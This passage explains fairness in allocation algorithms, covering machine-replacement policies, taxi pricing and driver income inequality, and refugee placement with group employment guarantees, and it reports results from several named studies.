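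The experiments used machines that wear out and a limited number of replacements. With 2 to 5 machines, the researchers could calculate the best possible score. In one version with five machines, it was 13.77. A learned policy scored 13.28, the Whittle index 12.47 and a rule that replaced every machine equally often 11.87. The equal rule gives every machine the same help, but it replaces some while they still work well and leaves others broken. In larger tests with 10 to 100 machines, the learned policy still scored higher than the Whittle index.

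#### A platform and its drivers

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) extends the theorem to a platform with its own goal that makes decisions affecting all participants, such as setting prices. The participants must still be identical. The result also covers many other fairness measures, as long as they don't depend on which participant gets which outcome and never rate a more unequal division of the same total as better.

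The tests used simulated taxis and trip records from New York, with 60 to 300 taxis in a 15-zone area and 10 to 60 in a smaller part of Midtown. In the smaller area, the drivers' Gini score was within about 4% of their average income when the platform set a separate price for each route. The learned policy decides only how many taxis take each trip, so a separate step has to pick the drivers. When that step always favored the taxis with the lowest numbers, average income hardly changed, but the Gini score clearly fell. An operator could therefore lose most of the fairness through the way it picks drivers, even though that step looks like a technical detail.

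The extension leaves open the problem of mixed populations, in which patients differ in how much they benefit from a call, just as people in the running example differ in how much the system gains by violating their rights. Shuffling labels does not help when the labels reflect real differences, so some conflict between improving the total and helping the worst-off person will usually remain.

#### Who has the lowest outcome

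The Gini score also doesn't show who is badly off. Outcomes of 9, 6 and 0 get the same score whichever of the three people gets nothing. *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, by Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, objects to such scores for this reason. It sets a band around the average and records how far each person falls outside it. The average here is 5, so a 20% band runs from 4 to 6, and the person with 9 is outside it by 3 and the person with 0 by 4.

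This list shows who needs help. But their training method reduces it to one number, which measures how unevenly the deviations from the band are distributed. If one of two people gets 10 and the other gets nothing, both are outside the band by the same amount, so the measure is zero. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of a deviation often matters, and suggest measuring deviations above and below the average separately. To guarantee a minimum, designers would do better to limit each person's shortfall directly.

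### Placing refugees

Resettlement agencies decide where in a country refugees will live, and good places are scarce. Some agencies use algorithms that predict each person's chance of finding work in each location and maximize total employment. Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023) use a simple example in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* to show what this can do to a group. Groups A and B have 50 members each, and two locations have room for 50 people each. Members of A have a 90% chance of finding work in location 1 and a 70% chance in location 2. Members of B have a 20% chance in location 1 and a 10% chance in location 2.

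| Rule | Expected jobs in A | Expected jobs in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize total employment | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Give each group at least what random placement would | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Make the lowest group rate as high as possible | 35 | 10 | 45 |

Maximizing employment sends everyone in B to the worse location, because a place in location 1 raises the chance of employment by 20 percentage points for a member of A and only 10 for a member of B. This is so even though those 10 points would double the B member's chances.

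Freund and colleagues then used data from 2016 on 1,175 refugee cases in the United States and 1,543 in the Netherlands. They grouped the American cases by 26 countries of origin, and the Dutch cases by age or education. Besides the two guarantees in the table, they tested a third that gives each group a share of the places at every location in proportion to the group's size, and lets the group make the best use of those places.

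Maximizing employment left most groups at least as well off as random placement would have, but it fell far short of the stronger guarantees for some groups, including the two oldest Dutch age groups, one education group and several nationalities in the United States. In several of the tests, the worst-served group's predicted employment rate was less than half its guaranteed minimum. Random placement, which resembles what many countries do without an algorithm, also often failed to meet the guarantees and produced fewer jobs overall.

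To meet the guarantees, Freund and colleagues give each location a price and each group a multiplier. When a person arrives, the algorithm picks the location with the highest value of

(1 + group multiplier) × chance of work − price of the location

In the example, a multiplier of 1 for group B doubles the benefit of location 1 for B's members from 10 points to 20. They can then compete equally with members of group A, so the algorithm can divide the places between the groups.

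This worked well for the Dutch groups, which had at least 30 members each. On average, the worst-served group reached at least 91% of its guaranteed minimum. It worked badly for small groups, and the smallest American group had only one member. A second algorithm therefore reserves some places in every location. If a group might otherwise miss its minimum, the algorithm sends its members to the locations where they have the best chance of work. With this algorithm, the worst-served American group reached at least 92% of its minimum on average.

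The guarantees reduced total employment only slightly. The multipliers lowered it by at most about 1%, and the reserved places by at most about another 1%, although the paper's summary gives a wider range of 1% to 5%. All these figures are predicted chances of employment, and the method assumes the predictions are accurate. If the model underestimates how well a group would do in a good location, the group's guaranteed minimum will be too low.

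The group guarantee in effect protected one refugee individually, because they were the only refugee from their country. The largest American group had 331 members, and its guarantee covered only their average. The multiplier raises every member's score by the same factor, so the best places still go to the members who gain most from them.
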